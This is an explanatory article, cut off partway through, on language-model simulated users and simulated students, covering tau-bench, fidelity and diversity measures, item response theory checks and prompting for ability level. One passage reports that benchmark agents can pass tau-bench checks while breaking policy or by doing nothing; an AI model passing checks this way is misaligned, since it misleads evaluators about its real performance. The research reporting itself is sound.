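# Simulated users built from language models: fidelity, diversity and control of ability level

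## What simulated users are and what they are used for

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with a dialogue agent, such as a homework tutor or an airline's customer-service assistant. Developers use simulated users because they can judge an agent's quality only in conversation, and recruiting people for thousands of trial conversations is slow and expensive. Today the program is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, given a description of the person it should play. A simulated user that plays a student is called a simulated learner, and its description normally covers how much the student knows.

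A pupil who cannot borrow might work out 4 1/3 − 2 2/3 by first subtracting the whole numbers to get 2. Because 2/3 is larger than 1/3, she then subtracts 1/3 from 2/3 and gets 1/3, so her answer is 2 1/3. The correct method rewrites 4 1/3 as 3 4/3 and gives 1 2/3. A company that wants to know whether its tutor can find and correct this error could recruit pupils who make it or ask a language model to play one, although the model's knowledge of the right answer is a problem.

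### The loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tasks that many later studies reuse, shows the basic loop in a simple form. Each task has a written instruction that goes to the simulated user but not to the agent. In one task, the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

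The model playing Mei Davis opens with a request. The agent, also a language model, has the shop's policy and software tools for reading and changing the order database. It looks things up and replies. The user's model then writes its next message from the hidden instruction and the chat history, which includes the agent's replies but not its lookups. The conversation ends when the user's model emits an end marker.

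In τ-bench, a program scores the result by a fixed rule. It compares the database with the single correct end state (here, the water bottle returned and nothing else changed) and checks that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. This works only if the instruction allows a single correct outcome, so the designers ran each task, looked for ambiguities, and rewrote the instruction until they found none. The conversation can still take different paths to that outcome.

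Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass this kind of check even if it filed the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy. *τ-bench* also contains tasks in which the database should not change, for instance because the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones.

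The alternative is to have another language model, called a judge, read the conversation and grade it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used two judges, each grading from 0 to 10. They showed the judges the user's goal, which was hidden from the agent, so the judges could check whether the agent had worked it out. The simulated user can also do the grading itself, much as a customer fills in a survey after a call. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat writing the user's messages and grading the agent as separate roles, and measure likeness to people in each. That seems right, since a simulator could write like a customer but grade far more generously than one.

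### Testing an agent and training one

In testing, the agent stays fixed and developers score its conversations with the simulated user. Unlike a script of messages written in advance, a simulated user like the one in *τ-bench* can base its second message on the agent's first reply. *SimulatorArena* (2025) attributes the unnatural, shallow conversations in older tests to pre-written messages. A simulated user can also make the same request many times in different words, which let Yao and colleagues measure how often an agent succeeds in every one of *k* attempts. Their agent built on GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but only about 25% in all eight attempts.

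Training uses the score to change the agent. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent holds many conversations, each conversation receives a reward, and an algorithm makes replies that led to high rewards more likely. Suh and colleagues trained their agent this way on conversations of up to five user messages, using the judges' average grade as the reward.

The simulated user has a larger role in reinforcement learning than in a test because it acts as the environment, which is whatever responds to the agent's action and so determines the situation the agent faces next. A walking robot's environment is the floor and gravity, and a tutor's is the pupil. Let *s* be the conversation so far, *a* the agent's reply and *u* the user's next message. The next situation is *s*, *a* and *u* joined together. Since *s* and *a* are already fixed, the probability of each possible next situation is P(*u*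 | *s*, *a*), the probability that the user responds with *u*.

Suppose a tutor asks the borrowing pupil, "Can you take 2/3 from 1/3?" She might say yes, it's 1/3, or that she doesn't know, or that she hates fractions. Each reply calls for a different next move, and a tutor gets to practise a move only if some pupil's reply calls for it. If the simulated pupil always says she now sees that she has to borrow, the tutor will learn to ask one question and congratulate her. Suh and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the fact that language models playing users tend to be predictable, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

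Developers can avoid only part of this by training on recordings of real conversations, because a recording shows how a person responded to the old system's reply, not how she would have responded to a better one. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) also reports that some research groups were then working with around 10^87 possible dialogue states, while a typical collection held about a thousand annotated dialogues.

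### Three ways of building one

The oldest simulators use rules or statistics fitted to dialogue data, and neither kind handles open-ended talk well. The best-known rule-based design, the agenda-based simulator of 2007, starts with a user goal, turns it into a stack of things to bring up, and works through the stack as the agent responds. *MUSE* (2026) describes rule-based simulators as controllable but laborious to write and hard to adapt to a new subject. Statistical simulators imitate recorded conversations. If callers who hear "Where are you flying from?" usually name a city and sometimes add a date, the simulator does the same at the same rates.

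Role-play prompting needs no data. The developer instructs a general-purpose language model to act as a certain user with a certain goal, and may also tell it not to give too much detail. Suh and colleagues tried opening the conversation with a real person's first message and adding traits such as impatience. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) cites work in which models play an expert or a person in a particular emotional state. The usual criticism is that a model trained to be a helpful assistant is unusually cooperative and well organised when it plays a user.

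The remaining option is fine-tuning, which means further training a language model on the human turns of real conversations so that it learns to produce what the person wrote next. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on WildChat, a large collection of people's exchanges with two OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. The people in their study preferred the agent trained against this simulator to the one trained against a role-playing model. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulators on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and found that four models specially trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour were less like people overall than the best prompted ones. A fine-tuned simulator resembles the people in its data doing what they were doing at the time, and casually chatting with an assistant is quite different from a customer-service task such as cancelling a flight.

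### From buggy subtraction to simulated callers

Simulated learners are decades older than language models. Around 1980, a group including Brown and VanLehn ran diagnostic programs over thousands of pupils' subtraction work and catalogued precisely defined systematic errors, or "bugs". One bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 42 − 18 comes to 36. VanLehn (1990), in *Two Pseudo-Students*, then described Sierra, a program that induced procedures, often wrong ones, from the worked examples in a textbook's lessons. Sierra learned 63 different procedures from two American textbooks. VanLehn gave these the same test that 1,147 real children had taken, and they reproduced between 52% and 85% of the children's bugs, depending on how he matched the two sets. The aim was to find bad lessons before they were used with children. Sierra's errors suggested, for example,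 that spreading borrowing over several graded lessons led pupils to learn too narrow a rule at the start. Such programs took a lot of work to build because someone had to encode the subject by hand, and checks as careful as VanLehn's did not become the norm. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half the studies offered no validation of their simulated learners.

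Research on telephone dialogue systems came to simulation separately. Engineers first wanted it for assessing systems before public release and, from the late 1990s, for optimising them, as *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* recounts. The early model of Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini chose the caller's next action based only on the system's last action, using the probability P(user action | system action). A simulated caller could therefore say he was flying from New York and, when asked for his destination, answer New York. Scheffler and Young solved this problem by giving the caller a fixed goal and mapping every path a call could take, but each task needed a new map. Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the goal, P(user action | system action, goal), but set their values by hand. In 2018, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation* trained a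 neural network on real people's calls to a restaurant-finding service, then used it in place of an agenda-based simulator to train a dialogue system by RL.

### Fidelity and diversity

Fidelity is how closely a simulated user's behaviour matches that of the people it represents. The term means little unless the writer specifies which aspect of behaviour is being compared. For example, each of the New York caller's replies is one a real caller might give, but the conversation as a whole makes no sense.

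A single simulated reply can be checked fairly directly. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Schatzmann, Georgila and Young gave the simulator each system turn from real dialogues it had not seen, along with the preceding history, and counted how many actions in its reply matched the real caller's. A whole conversation is harder to judge. The simulated user should keep the same goal, constraints, manner and knowledge throughout, but once a new agent replies differently from the recorded one, the recording no longer contains the right answer to compare with. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call fidelity across a whole conversation trace-level fidelity. They distinguish it from population-level fidelity, which is whether many simulated users together show the patterns of many real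 ones.

Diversity is the extent to which a set of simulated users varies as the real population does. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young wanted a simulator that could represent all callers, including those far from the average, and they recognized that summary statistics can easily mislead. If real calls last *n* turns on average, a program that always hangs up after exactly *n* turns matches that average even though all its calls are the same length.

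Good results at one level can hide bad ones at another. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, for example by swapping the user's goal or instructing the user to approve broken work, and then tested whether the evaluation methods of four earlier studies detected the damage. The best method detected six of the ten kinds and the worst detected none. The researchers also compared six simulators on both kinds of fidelity and on a more practical measure, whether the simulators put competing agents in the right order. No simulator came first on all three.

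For the pupil with the borrowing error, fidelity of the reply means answering 2 1/3. Fidelity over the conversation means that when the tutor moves on to 5 1/4 − 2 3/4, she answers 3 2/4 by the same wrong rule and does not suddenly explain regrouping as a teacher would. Fidelity of the population means a class in which some pupils borrow correctly, some make her mistake and others make different ones, in roughly the proportions found in a real school, whereas a class of thirty perfect copies of her would have no diversity.

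### Why learners are the sharpest test case

Simulated pupils' answers to set arithmetic questions can be checked against the recorded wrong answers of large numbers of real children. No such record exists for what an annoyed customer should have written in a conversation that never took place. Eedi, a maths-teaching company, collects pupils' answers to multiple-choice diagnostic questions and tags each question with the small skill it tests (*What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?*). *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses pupils' answers to infer the faulty procedure behind them. With records like these, researchers can compare how often real and simulated pupils at a given level give a particular wrong answer. Item response theory, a family of statistical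 models, helps by putting pupils' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. There are fewer records of what pupils say while being taught, so simulated lessons are harder to check in this way.

Learners are also harder to simulate than customers in one respect. To play Mei Davis, a model only has to adopt some wishes and a mood, but to play the borrowing pupil, it has to hide a skill it has. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They also distinguish simulating a student's performance at one moment from simulating how she learns. A developer testing a tutor needs both, because every tutor will look useless if the simulated pupil never grasps borrowing, and good if she grasps it at the first hint.

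## How to check that a simulated learner performs at its assigned level

Before using a simulated pupil with a tutor, a developer should give it a test, preferably one that real pupils have already taken. The simplest checks need little more than the scores of a batch of simulated pupils, and if the simulator fails these, the developer can skip the rest. More demanding checks compare the simulated answers with real pupils' recorded answers, question by question.

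### The one-parameter model

Most of the checks use item response theory. In its simplest form, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, a learner has a single number, her ability θ. A question, which test designers call an item, also has a single number, its difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the learner's ability θ and the item's difficulty b. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is 1 above difficulty, and 27% when ability is 1 below.

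Suppose a test has three items, with difficulties −1, 0 and 1. A learner's expected score out of 3 is the sum of her chances of answering each item correctly.

| Ability θ | Item with b = −1 | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 2.11 |

These are averages over many learners. A learner at θ = −1 scores 0 about 32% of the time, 1 about 48%, 2 about 18% and 3 about 2%. One sitting of such a short test is weak evidence of ability, because nearly a fifth of learners at this level will get two or three items right by luck.

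Analysts take a table of right and wrong answers and choose the abilities and difficulties that make those answers most probable. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average ability of the human sample to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If they fit the model to simulated answers alone, the same convention sets the average simulated ability to 0 however strong the simulated learners are, and any extra skill makes the items look too easy.

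The simple formula covers only right and wrong answers, but written answers often earn partial credit. *SMART* (Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a method for training simulated students, uses reading-comprehension answers that human markers scored 0, 1 or 2. Its formula adds one number for how sharply an item separates weaker from stronger learners and another for each step up in score, but the checks work in much the same way.

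### Scores that follow the assigned ability

A developer can first give the same items to simulated learners at several assigned ability levels and check whether the average score rises with each level. In the three-item example, the averages should be close to 0.89, 1.50 and 2.11.

The monotonicity score in Benedetto and colleagues' *Using LLMs to Simulate Students' Responses to Exam Questions* (2024) measures whether answers become more accurate as the level named in the prompt goes up. On a set of science questions, GPT-3.5 reached 0.86 and the stronger GPT-4 only 0.74, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. Benedetto's group called this a "curse of hyperaccuracy". Both models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but newer models have the same problem. *From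 Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reuses the score on several hundred SAT algebra questions, with models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A model told to play a student with low mastery still tended to answer according to its own ability.

A simulator's scores can rise with the assigned level and still be far from those of real learners. If its learners average 2.5, 2.7 and 2.9 at the three levels, the order is correct, but even the weakest group outperforms real learners at θ = 1.

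Ability alignment is a finer version of the same check, because it uses individual learners instead of group averages. Scarlatos and colleagues call it θ-Align and define it as the Spearman correlation between the ability assigned to a simulated student and the score of that student's answer. Spearman's correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if learners with higher assigned abilities always score higher, around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A simulator can have sensible group averages and still get a low value if its individual learners score almost at random.

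Even a perfect simulator would not reach an ability alignment of 1. If the learners in the three-item example are split equally among the three abilities and all follow the formula exactly, ability alignment is only about 0.55, because chance changes the order of their scores. A longer test raises that ceiling. Calculating the ceiling for the test being used helps show whether a figure is poor.

Ability alignment also ignores how high the scores are, so the next step is to estimate ability again from the learner's answers. The analyst fixes the item difficulties at the values estimated from real pupils' answers and finds the θ that makes the simulated answers most probable. In the one-parameter model, this estimate depends only on how many items the learner got right, and it is the ability at which her expected score equals her actual score. On a test of thirty items, ten at each of the three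 difficulties, a simulated learner assigned θ = −1 who gets 20 right has an estimated ability of about 0.8, with a standard error of roughly 0.4. Her estimate is 1.8 above her assigned level, too large a gap to be luck.

Performance above the assigned level is usually called over-competence. In *Can LLMs Interpret Psychometric Parameters?*, Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) call it "over-knowledge" and set out to quantify it. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) found in *Too Smart for Its Own Good* that simulated learners exceed their profiles much more often than they fall short of them, and they cite Fukuhara and Domingue's work as consistent with this. They also define the opposite fault, under-competence, in which a learner fails to show knowledge included in her profile.

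Zhou, Liu and colleagues re-estimated ability in this way on a test of 15 fraction subtractions that 536 American middle-school pupils had taken. They first asked eight model configurations to predict a typical pupil's answers, with no other information about the pupil. On a scale where real pupils average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the learners simulated by Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode averaged 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so they were too able and hardly varied. Those simulated by Mistral Small 3.2, a weaker model, averaged −0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so they were too weak and varied just as little.

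Other tests give similar results for strong models. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used item response theory to compare 11 models with real pupils on reading and mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US national test. Strong general-purpose models ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of pupils in the grade tested.

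### The spread of scores

The simplest way to compare simulated learners with a real population is by average score, but this check is also the easiest to pass by accident. A simulator that ignores the question and answers every item correctly 30% of the time has an expected score of 0.90 on the three-item test, close to the 0.89 of real learners at θ = −1. But it gets the hardest item right as often as the easiest, whereas real learners at that level get the hardest right 12% of the time and the easiest 50%. A tutor choosing what to teach next couldn't use this simulator to find out what such pupils find hard.

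Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole distribution of scores. Let P be the share of real learners at each score, Q the share of simulated ones, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where the sums run over the possible scores. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when they do not overlap at all. JSD exposes a simulator whose learners all get the same score. For learners at θ = −1 on the three-item test, a simulator that always scores 3 has a JSD of 0.94.

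But the 30% simulator also passes this check. Its JSD is about 0.002 because its learners happen to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 items right in nearly the same proportions as real learners.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a more reliable check because it takes difficulty into account. The analyst sorts the items into bands by how many real pupils got them right, measures the absolute gap between the human and simulated success rates in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the items. If each of the three items forms its own band, the 30% simulator is 20 percentage points too low on the easy item, 3 too high on the middle one and 18 too high on the hard one. These errors cancel in the overall average, but the ECE is 0.14.

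### Which items are hard

The remaining checks on right and wrong answers compare items instead of learners. The analyst computes each item's difficulty from the real answers and again from the simulated ones, then compares the two. Difficulty can be the share of learners who got the item right or the b of the fitted model. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Psychometric Alignment* that comparing scores alone can mislead, and they instead correlate the fitted item parameters of the two populations. For the 30% simulator, that correlation would be close to zero because its item difficulties differ only by chance.

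A high correlation between estimated and actual item difficulties is necessary, but the error can still be large. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Respondents for Item Evaluation*, had GPT-3.5 answer test items, and its answers put the items in nearly the right order of difficulty, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87. But as Zhou, Liu and colleagues point out, the root-mean-square error was 1.90. That is large for items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

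An error of that size would make an item that half of average learners can do look like one that 13% or 87% of them can do. It is also larger than the error from guessing 0 for every item, which would be about 1.15 if the real difficulties are spread evenly between −2 and 2.

The two measures disagree because correlation ignores shifts and stretches of the scale. If simulated learners are all much too able, every item looks easier by a similar amount and their order of difficulty stays the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles*, chose Spearman's correlation for this property because their four sets of exam questions recorded difficulty in different ways. When they asked more than twenty models to predict difficulties directly, the advanced models' predictions were bunched together and skewed towards easy, which a rank correlation cannot show. It is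 sensible to report the correlation, the root-mean-square error and the signed average error together, because the signed error shows whether the simulated learners find the items too easy or too hard.

Li and colleagues also had the models take the exams and fitted a Rasch model to their answers, as if each model were a student. The resulting difficulty estimates matched human difficulties even less well than the direct predictions did, and many items that people found hard were trivial for the models. This suggests that letting a weaker model make its own mistakes isn't enough to reproduce human difficulty.

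When nearly every simulated learner gets an item right, the item's estimated difficulty also becomes unreliable, because the answers show only that it is far below everyone's ability. In the fraction test, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning and no pupil profile produced difficulty estimates that were 5.96 too low on average.

### One half of the pupils against the other

These figures mean little unless we know how a second group of real pupils would score on the same measure. Two samples from one population never agree perfectly, and a simulator can't reasonably be expected to match real pupils more closely than two groups of real pupils match each other.

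Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, show how to obtain that reference. They used about 71,800 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to reading-comprehension questions. They divided the pupils into two halves of 40 classes each, used one half as the target, and scored the other half as though it were a simulator. They kept each class together because classmates share a teacher, so splitting them across the halves would make the halves look more alike than they are.

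They then built a simulated counterpart for every pupil in the target half and had it answer the same questions. They instructed the model to answer as a typical 10–11 year old would and reminded it that the student may not always be right. The figures here are for Llama-3.3-70B, one of their six models, with two other comparisons. One is random guessing, and the other changes the model's correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matches that of the real pupils.

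| Measure | Other half of real pupils | Prompted model | Prompted model, answers spoiled at random | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average score | 0.026 | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.309 |
| JSD | 0.006 | 0.679 | 0.102 | 0.518 |
| ECE | 0.027 | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.306 |
| Item difficulty, Pearson | 0.895 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.409 |
| Item difficulty, Spearman | 0.845 | 0.179 | 0.065 | 0.319 |

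The spoiled answers are a real-data counterpart to the 30% simulator. Their average is closer to the target than the other real pupils' average, but this only shows the limit of what comparing averages can measure. Their JSD is also reasonable. However, the Spearman correlation falls to 0.065, because spoiling answers at random ignores which questions are hard.

The prompted model averaged 97% correct where the real pupils averaged 69%. More surprisingly, random guessing had a better Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) and higher difficulty correlations than any of the six prompted models. The higher correlations probably come from the format of the questions. Questions that asked pupils to tick every correct box are hard for both a guesser and a ten-year-old, while true-or-false questions are easier for both. A difficulty correlation of 0.3 on a mixed-format test may therefore have nothing to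 do with reading.

Balog and Bakken treat the human-to-human figures as an upper bound. For the correlations, that bound is slightly too low, because both halves of the human sample contain sampling noise. A simulator that produced every item's true difficulty would add no noise and could reach a Pearson correlation of about 0.95. No simulator in their study came close enough for this to matter.

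Comparison with a trivial rule is also useful when a model's accuracy looks good. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested four open models on predicting whether real students would answer questions correctly. Always predicting "correct" did nearly as well as any of them. A model can therefore reach a respectable accuracy by learning only that most answers are correct.

### The same wrong answers

All the measures so far reduce an answer to right or wrong, which leaves out much of what a tutor needs. The pupil who cannot borrow answers 4 1/3 − 2 2/3 with 2 1/3. A simulated pupil who adds the numbers and answers 7 gets the same score, although a tutor would have to treat the two pupils very differently.

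With multiple-choice questions, the analyst can compare how often real and simulated pupils choose each wrong option. Suppose that 70% of the pupils who get a subtraction item wrong choose 2 1/3. A simulator that spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options would choose 2 1/3 in only a third of its wrong answers, even if it gets the item wrong as often as the pupils do.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses*, compared the answer distributions of 18 openly available models with those of real test-takers on multiple-choice items. They concluded that models should not replace people in trying out new test questions, at least without examples or further training. The models' distributions were also more like each other's than like people's, so agreement between two simulators should not be treated as evidence that either is realistic.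 Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for predicted difficulty.

Checking errors in open answers requires a description of the error itself. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compares real and simulated errors by the type of knowledge involved, where in the work the error occurs and the mechanism behind it. If the simulated learner has a mastery profile, a list of skills marked as mastered or not, her errors can also be tested without a record of real ones. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* measures whether a student makes more mistakes on items that need her weak skills than on items that need her strong ones, and whether lower mastery of a specific piece of knowledge goes with a higher error rate on the items that require it. If a simulator fails both tests, its errors don't follow from the profile.

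### What ability scores and automatic graders miss

A simulated learner can match an ability level without matching any particular pupil, because many different pupils share a level. Suppose two pupils get the same number of fraction subtractions right. One misses 7 3/5 − 4/5 because she cannot borrow. The other can borrow but misses 3/4 − 3/8 because she cannot find a common denominator. The one-parameter model gives them the same θ and predicts the same chance of success for both on every item, although each will almost always miss one of these two problems. A simulated learner could therefore pass every check on ability and difficulty with neither pupil's gaps, or with a mixture of both.

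Zhou, Liu and colleagues deal with this by checking each mastery profile separately. Their fraction test involves five skills, which makes 32 possible profiles. For each profile, they compared the simulated pupils' average score with the score implied by real pupils' data. The correlations were again high, at 0.92 or above for all eight configurations, but Mistral Small 3.2's scores were on average 4.2 points too low out of 15. The researchers also acknowledge that the test items come from a public software package used in research for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Developers who want a firm answer should use items that have never been published.

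Automatic grading can also introduce errors. A program can mark multiple-choice answers without error, but written answers need a judge, and with thousands of simulated answers that is usually another language model. Scarlatos and colleagues trained graders on answers that already had reliable scores. On Java exercises, where the score was the share of automatic tests a student's program passed, the grader's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.849 with the true ones. On the reading questions, agreement with human markers was 0.616 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. That is respectable for questions the grader has not seen before, but many answers still get the wrong mark.

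Grading errors can bias difficulty estimates even when the grader misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose that rate is 10%. Learners at θ = −1 get an item of difficulty 1 right 12% of the time, but the grader will report about 20%, because there are many more wrong answers to mistake for right ones. The item's difficulty, estimated from this group, would then be 0.42 instead of 1. WestEd's *NCSA Response Prediction* (2026), a set of slides addressed to US states by an education research organisation, reports that estimated difficulty is also too low when models generate the answers, especially for hard open-ended items. Grading may be only part of the cause, since simulated students who know too much would produce the same pattern.

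WestEd suggests that states ask whether panels of human experts have also scored the simulated answers, and whether the model performs well at very low and very high ability levels. Both questions are worth asking about any simulated learner. Teachers could mark a few hundred simulated answers mixed with real pupils' answers, without knowing which are which. Comparing their marks with the grader's would show whether the grader is equally strict with both. If it favours fluent prose, a simulated weak pupil who writes fluently will appear more able than intended, and the developer may spend weeks correcting the simulator when the grader is at fault.

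## Describing the learner to the model: labels, numbers and mastery profiles

The easiest way to give a simulated learner an ability level is to describe the level in the prompt. The obstacle is the competence paradox, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to how closely connected a model's knowledge is. For example, a model asked to play a pupil who has never understood borrowing in subtraction still knows the correct method. It cannot unlearn that method on request, so the method affects even its attempts to sound like the pupil.

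Telling a model to act as a weak student can have little effect on its accuracy. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, three models from three companies answered 379 SAT algebra questions under five profiles, ranging from a near-expert to a student with severe gaps. Accuracy was between 96.8% and 100% for every profile, even for a "struggling student who has low mastery of most algebra concepts". *StudentSim* (2026) cites other measurements in which simulated students differed from real ones in how many problems they solved and what kinds of errors they made.

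### What a description has to settle

Yuan and colleagues propose that developers write an "epistemic state specification" before generating anything. It sets the limits of a learner's knowledge by listing what she knows and can use at a given moment, where her errors come from, and whether and how her knowledge changes.

A simulated pupil who cannot borrow when subtracting fractions has to make consistent errors. If she subtracts the smaller fraction from the larger wherever a problem needs borrowing, she should answer 7 3/5 − 4/5 with 7 1/5 and 4 1/3 − 2 2/3 with 2 1/3. Her errors, in both answers and explanations, also have to be traceable to the stated gap, and rewording a problem shouldn't change them. She has to perform normally elsewhere, so she should still get 6/7 − 4/7 right, but without an expert's shortcuts. This last requirement rules out lowering her score by simply making the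 model worse at everything.

Yuan and colleagues also want developers to report how much of this they have specified, on a scale of five levels:

- E0, unspecified: the developer says nothing about what the learner knows, as in "act like a struggling fifth-grader".
- E1, static: the learner has a fixed set of gaps. GPTeach, a chat program in which new teaching assistants practise, gives each student a set confusion, for example about where in a program a variable is valid.
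- E2, curriculum-indexed: an outside signal updates what the learner knows. Agent4Edu, which generates answer data for adaptive tests, tracks each learner's proficiency and lets it decay along a forgetting curve.
- E3, misconception-structured: explicit wrong ideas cause the errors. MATHVC, a virtual maths class, writes specific mistakes into each character's model of the problem and blocks replies that use facts the character lacks.
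- E4, calibrated: the developer fits the learner's knowledge, and the way it changes, to records of real learners. An example would be a pupil whose chance of grasping borrowing after each hint comes from recorded lessons. None of the five systems that Yuan and colleagues classify reaches this level.

The scale combines two questions, how precisely the developer has described the errors and whether the learner can change. Under Yuan and colleagues' reporting card, a system qualifies for a level only if it also meets the criteria for every lower level, and E2 requires a state that updates. Yet they place *Generative Students*, a 2024 system, at E3 although its profiles never change. Developers would do better to report the two separately.

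The paper by Yuan and colleagues is theoretical and reports no experiments, and they acknowledge that the limits of a real model's knowledge fluctuate more than their scheme assumes. Evidence on whether a more detailed specification produces a more lifelike student has to come from studies that tried different descriptions and compared the results with real people.

### Grade labels

The vaguest descriptions name a level and leave the model to interpret it. Li and colleagues did this deliberately, telling models to act as students of low, average or high proficiency to see how the models understood those words. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports that, in such a test of more than 20 models, performance did not consistently follow the label and the most capable models were the worst at suppressing their knowledge.

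Srivatsa and colleagues, who found strong models near the top of the pupil range, also measured how much a grade label changes a model's estimated ability. They used 489 multiple-choice questions (249 in mathematics and 240 in reading) from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) for grades 4, 8 and 12. NAEP publishes the share of pupils who chose each option. If a share *p* of pupils answered a question correctly, its difficulty is approximately ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). They used these difficulties to estimate each model's ability, then converted it to a percentile by assuming that abilities in each grade follow a normal distribution, so an average pupil is at the 50th percentile.

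Each of the 11 models answered once with no label and then under three prompts. The shortest prompt told the model that it was an average student in the given grade. A longer one added that the model's reasoning, knowledge and mistakes should fit the grade. The longest told the model to consider first whether such a student would answer correctly and, if not, to give the wrong answer the student would most likely pick.

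The labels helped on average. In grade 4 mathematics, the models' average distance from the 50th percentile fell from 40.5 points to 27.5, and in grade 12 reading it fell from 25.4 to 15.2. It also fell in the other four combinations of grade and subject, but ended at 27 or higher in each.

Individual models reacted very differently. When told to be an average eighth-grader, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from the 98.5th percentile in mathematics to the 99.5th. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google tuned for teaching, fell from the 95th to the 53rd in grade 8 reading, which is almost exactly average, but stayed at the 94th in grade 8 mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th in grade 4 reading, about where random guessing would put it. The longest prompt changed scores most, though not always for the better, and no combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil in every grade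 and subject.

Some models matched the average student by accident. Without any label, Llama 2 13B scored at the 53rd percentile in grade 8 mathematics because it was weak at mathematics, but at the 95th in grade 8 reading. These models are at least one generation old, but the SAT result above includes much newer ones, so waiting for better models is unlikely to help.

Another limitation of a grade label is that it describes one average pupil, whereas some pupils in a tutor's class are two or three years ahead of others. A perfect score in this study would not reveal this limitation.

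### A bare ability number

An ability score means something only to a reader who knows which sample of people set the scale. A prompt such as "respond as a student with θ = −1.5" leaves that out, so the number is less precise than it looks. In the SMART study, Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that models with no dedicated training reached an ability alignment of 0.02 to 0.04 when given such numbers, so the models' scores were almost unrelated to the assigned level. Training raised the alignment to between 0.73 and 0.77.

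Numbering students from 1 to 5 avoids the problem of the sample but not the problem of the model's own ability. When Benedetto's group tried this with GPT-3.5, the highest-level student was 90% accurate and the model without a prompt was 92% accurate. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* treats the small gap as a sign that prompting pushes scores toward the ceiling. That argument seems weak, since the best of five students should score about as well as the model can. It is more worrying that unimportant changes in wording altered the results.

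### Achievement-level descriptions

Testing bodies often publish descriptions of what pupils at each level can do. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the ones NAEP publishes for its four levels. In the prompt, they gave the model a grade, a level and its definition, and told it to forget that it was an AI. For each of 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions, they simulated a class of 300 pupils, with 75 at Below Basic, 105 at Basic, 75 at Proficient and 45 at Advanced. They then compared the share of the class that answered correctly with the share of real pupils who did.

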